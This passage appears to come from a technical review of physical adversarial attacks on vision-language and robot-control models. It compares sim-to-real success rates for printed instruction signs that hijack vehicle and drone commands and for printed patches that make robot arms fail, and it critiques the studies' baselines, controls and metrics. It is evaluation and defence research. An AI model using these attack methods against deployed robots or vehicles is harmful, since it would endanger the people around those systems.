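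The table averages the figures for the same six models. These averages suggest that the simulators predicted the real result well, but the simulated and real results differ more when broken down by viewing angle.

| Viewing angle | Urban simulator | Indoor simulator | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 20° | 84% | 95% | 91% |
| 45° | 56% | 73% | 71% |
| 60° | 41% | 54% | 15% |

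Ling and colleagues describe the real attack as highly robust to viewpoint, which is reasonable up to 45 degrees but not at 60. Volunteers rated the lettering at 60 degrees as equally readable in simulated and real pictures, so human readability did not predict the difference between simulated and real results. The task may explain some of that difference, because the real vehicle was navigating, while the urban simulator's rates at 0 degrees closely match its results for question answering. Average success on the real vehicle also fell with distance, from 93% at 1 metre to 23% at 5 metres.

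The results tables don't list the number of physical trials or the success rate without a sign. The missing baseline matters because "stop" was one of the vehicle's normal commands and may be the correct output even without a sign.

Burbano and colleagues measured a baseline in a flight simulator. With no sign present, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, although they do not give the number of runs.

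Their hardware test used a different task, in which a second vehicle blocked the robotic vehicle's path and an attack succeeded if the model gave the command to proceed. The table compares the results of this test with those of their digital test on street photographs they had not used to design the signs.

| Model | Street photographs, no sign | Street photographs, pasted sign | Robot's photographs, no sign | Printed sign on the obstacle | Printed sign beside the path |
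|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The attack gain was larger with printed signs for both models. This shows that a printed instruction can still work when seen through a real camera. It doesn't establish that printing strengthens the attack, because the scenes differed and the team designed new signs for the robot.

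The researchers scored commands the model gave in response to photographs, so this model-level result does not show how often the vehicle would have hit the obstacle. They also removed the sign's support for the clean test. Testing a board with unrelated text would show how much of the effect came from the instruction and how much from adding an object with writing on it.

Both sign studies tested models released in 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to current ones.

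### Printed patches and robot arms

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested patches on OpenVLA, an open robot-control model. They simulated 1,000 runs for each of four groups of tasks. At one of their main settings, between 72.8% and 90.7% of runs failed.

The physical test used an 18-centimetre printed patch, mounted facing the camera above a real robot arm. The arm attempted two tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch lowered the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

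The real arm failed in 88% and 92% of attacked runs, about as often as the simulated one. But it also failed in 28% and 42% of runs without the patch, so the patch raised the failure rate by 60 and 50 percentage points, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. The tables of simulation results count every failed run as a success for the attack and do not list the failure rate without a patch, so readers cannot calculate how much the patch's effect changed between simulation and hardware.

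The physical tests also did not include a plain or random patch as a control. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, show why this control matters for robots. They tested five control models in simulation, with 400 runs per model and condition. On one model, a random patch cut average success from 95.5% to 62.25%, more than half of the drop caused by the strongest optimised patch, which cut it to 32.5%. On another model, the random patch lowered success only from 99% to 92.25%, while the optimised patch lowered it to 36.75%.

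Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot, but they give the numbers only in a supplement. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes three trials in which a real robot failed with the patch present, too few to estimate the attack's success rate. The paper also explains that attacks may transfer poorly to hardware because smoothing of the arm's movements and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for wrong decisions.

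### When most decisions are wrong but most tasks succeed

In a hypothetical test, a patched robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. Each run has 20 decisions. The first 19 move the arm, and the last releases the cup. Five correct movements are enough to reach the shelf. A wrong movement wastes time, but the next picture shows the arm's new position, so the model can correct the mistake. A wrong release drops the cup.

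| Runs | Wrong movements per run | Final release | Wrong decisions in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 of 19 | Correct | 98 of 140 | Cup on the shelf |
| 3 | 13 of 19 | Wrong | 42 of 60 | Cup dropped |
| All 10 | | | 140 of 200 (70%) | 3 failures (30%) |

Every run contains 14 wrong decisions, so failed and successful runs have the same decision error rate. A patch that affected only the release would make 5% of decisions wrong but could cause every run to fail. With ten runs, the 95% interval for the 30% rate is about 7% to 65%.

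Wrong decisions are difficult to measure during a run because, after the first deviation, the arm is in a position it never reached in the clean run, so a different movement may be the right one. The tester can instead save the pictures and run the model on matched versions with and without the patch. This measures the patch's effect on each decision, while complete runs measure whether the robot recovers.

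Recovery can still cost time. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore use a second score, which is 1 for a failed run and otherwise measures delay:

delay score = extra steps under attack ÷ (step limit + 1 − steps without attack)

If a task takes 100 steps without the patch and 160 with it, and the limit is 220, the score is 60 ÷ 121, or about 0.5. Across the four groups of tasks, the ordinary ASR averaged 81.0% and this combined score averaged 89.3%. Reporting failures and delays separately would be clearer, since a late delivery and a broken cup may have very different consequences.

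Recording which step failed also helps. Liu and colleagues placed a patch under the second of two objects that a robot had to move. In 87% to 90% of failed runs, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This supports their claim that the patch's position determines which part of the task fails.

### Resetting the robot

Liu and colleagues tested every patch in simulation from the same ten starting states per task, and ran 16,000 episodes in their main comparison without resetting anything by hand. With a real arm, someone has to put each object back, and a centimetre's difference in its position may decide whether the gripper catches it. If each run took three minutes, the 200 physical runs by Wang, Han and colleagues would have taken ten hours.

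Tape marks and a reference photograph help the tester restore the scene. As in other physical tests, the tester should mix attack and control runs in a random order. If the model stores earlier pictures or messages, the tester should clear them too, as with a car that remembers signs. The person resetting the scene can see the patch, so success should depend on a rule fixed beforehand, such as whether the bottle is inside the pot when time runs out.

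### What carries over from detector testing

Tests of vision-language models and robots still need clean baselines, same-size controls, independent trials and results mapped by distance and angle. Confidence and overlap thresholds usually do not apply, because the output is a reply or a movement. When the attack is a sign, the controls should include a blank board and one with harmless text, and the tester should record the letter height in pixels. A penalty for unprintable colours matters less when the attack depends on readable words.

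The log should also record the exact question, the system prompt, the randomness setting and the amount of reasoning allowed. On one model in RedPhys, allowing reasoning raised PromptInject's success rate from 54.6% to about 67% but hardly changed the results of image attacks.

An attack method that works on detectors may transfer poorly to vision-language models. Burbano and colleagues optimised a conventional patch to make a vision-language model choose the unsafe roof. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to only 40%.
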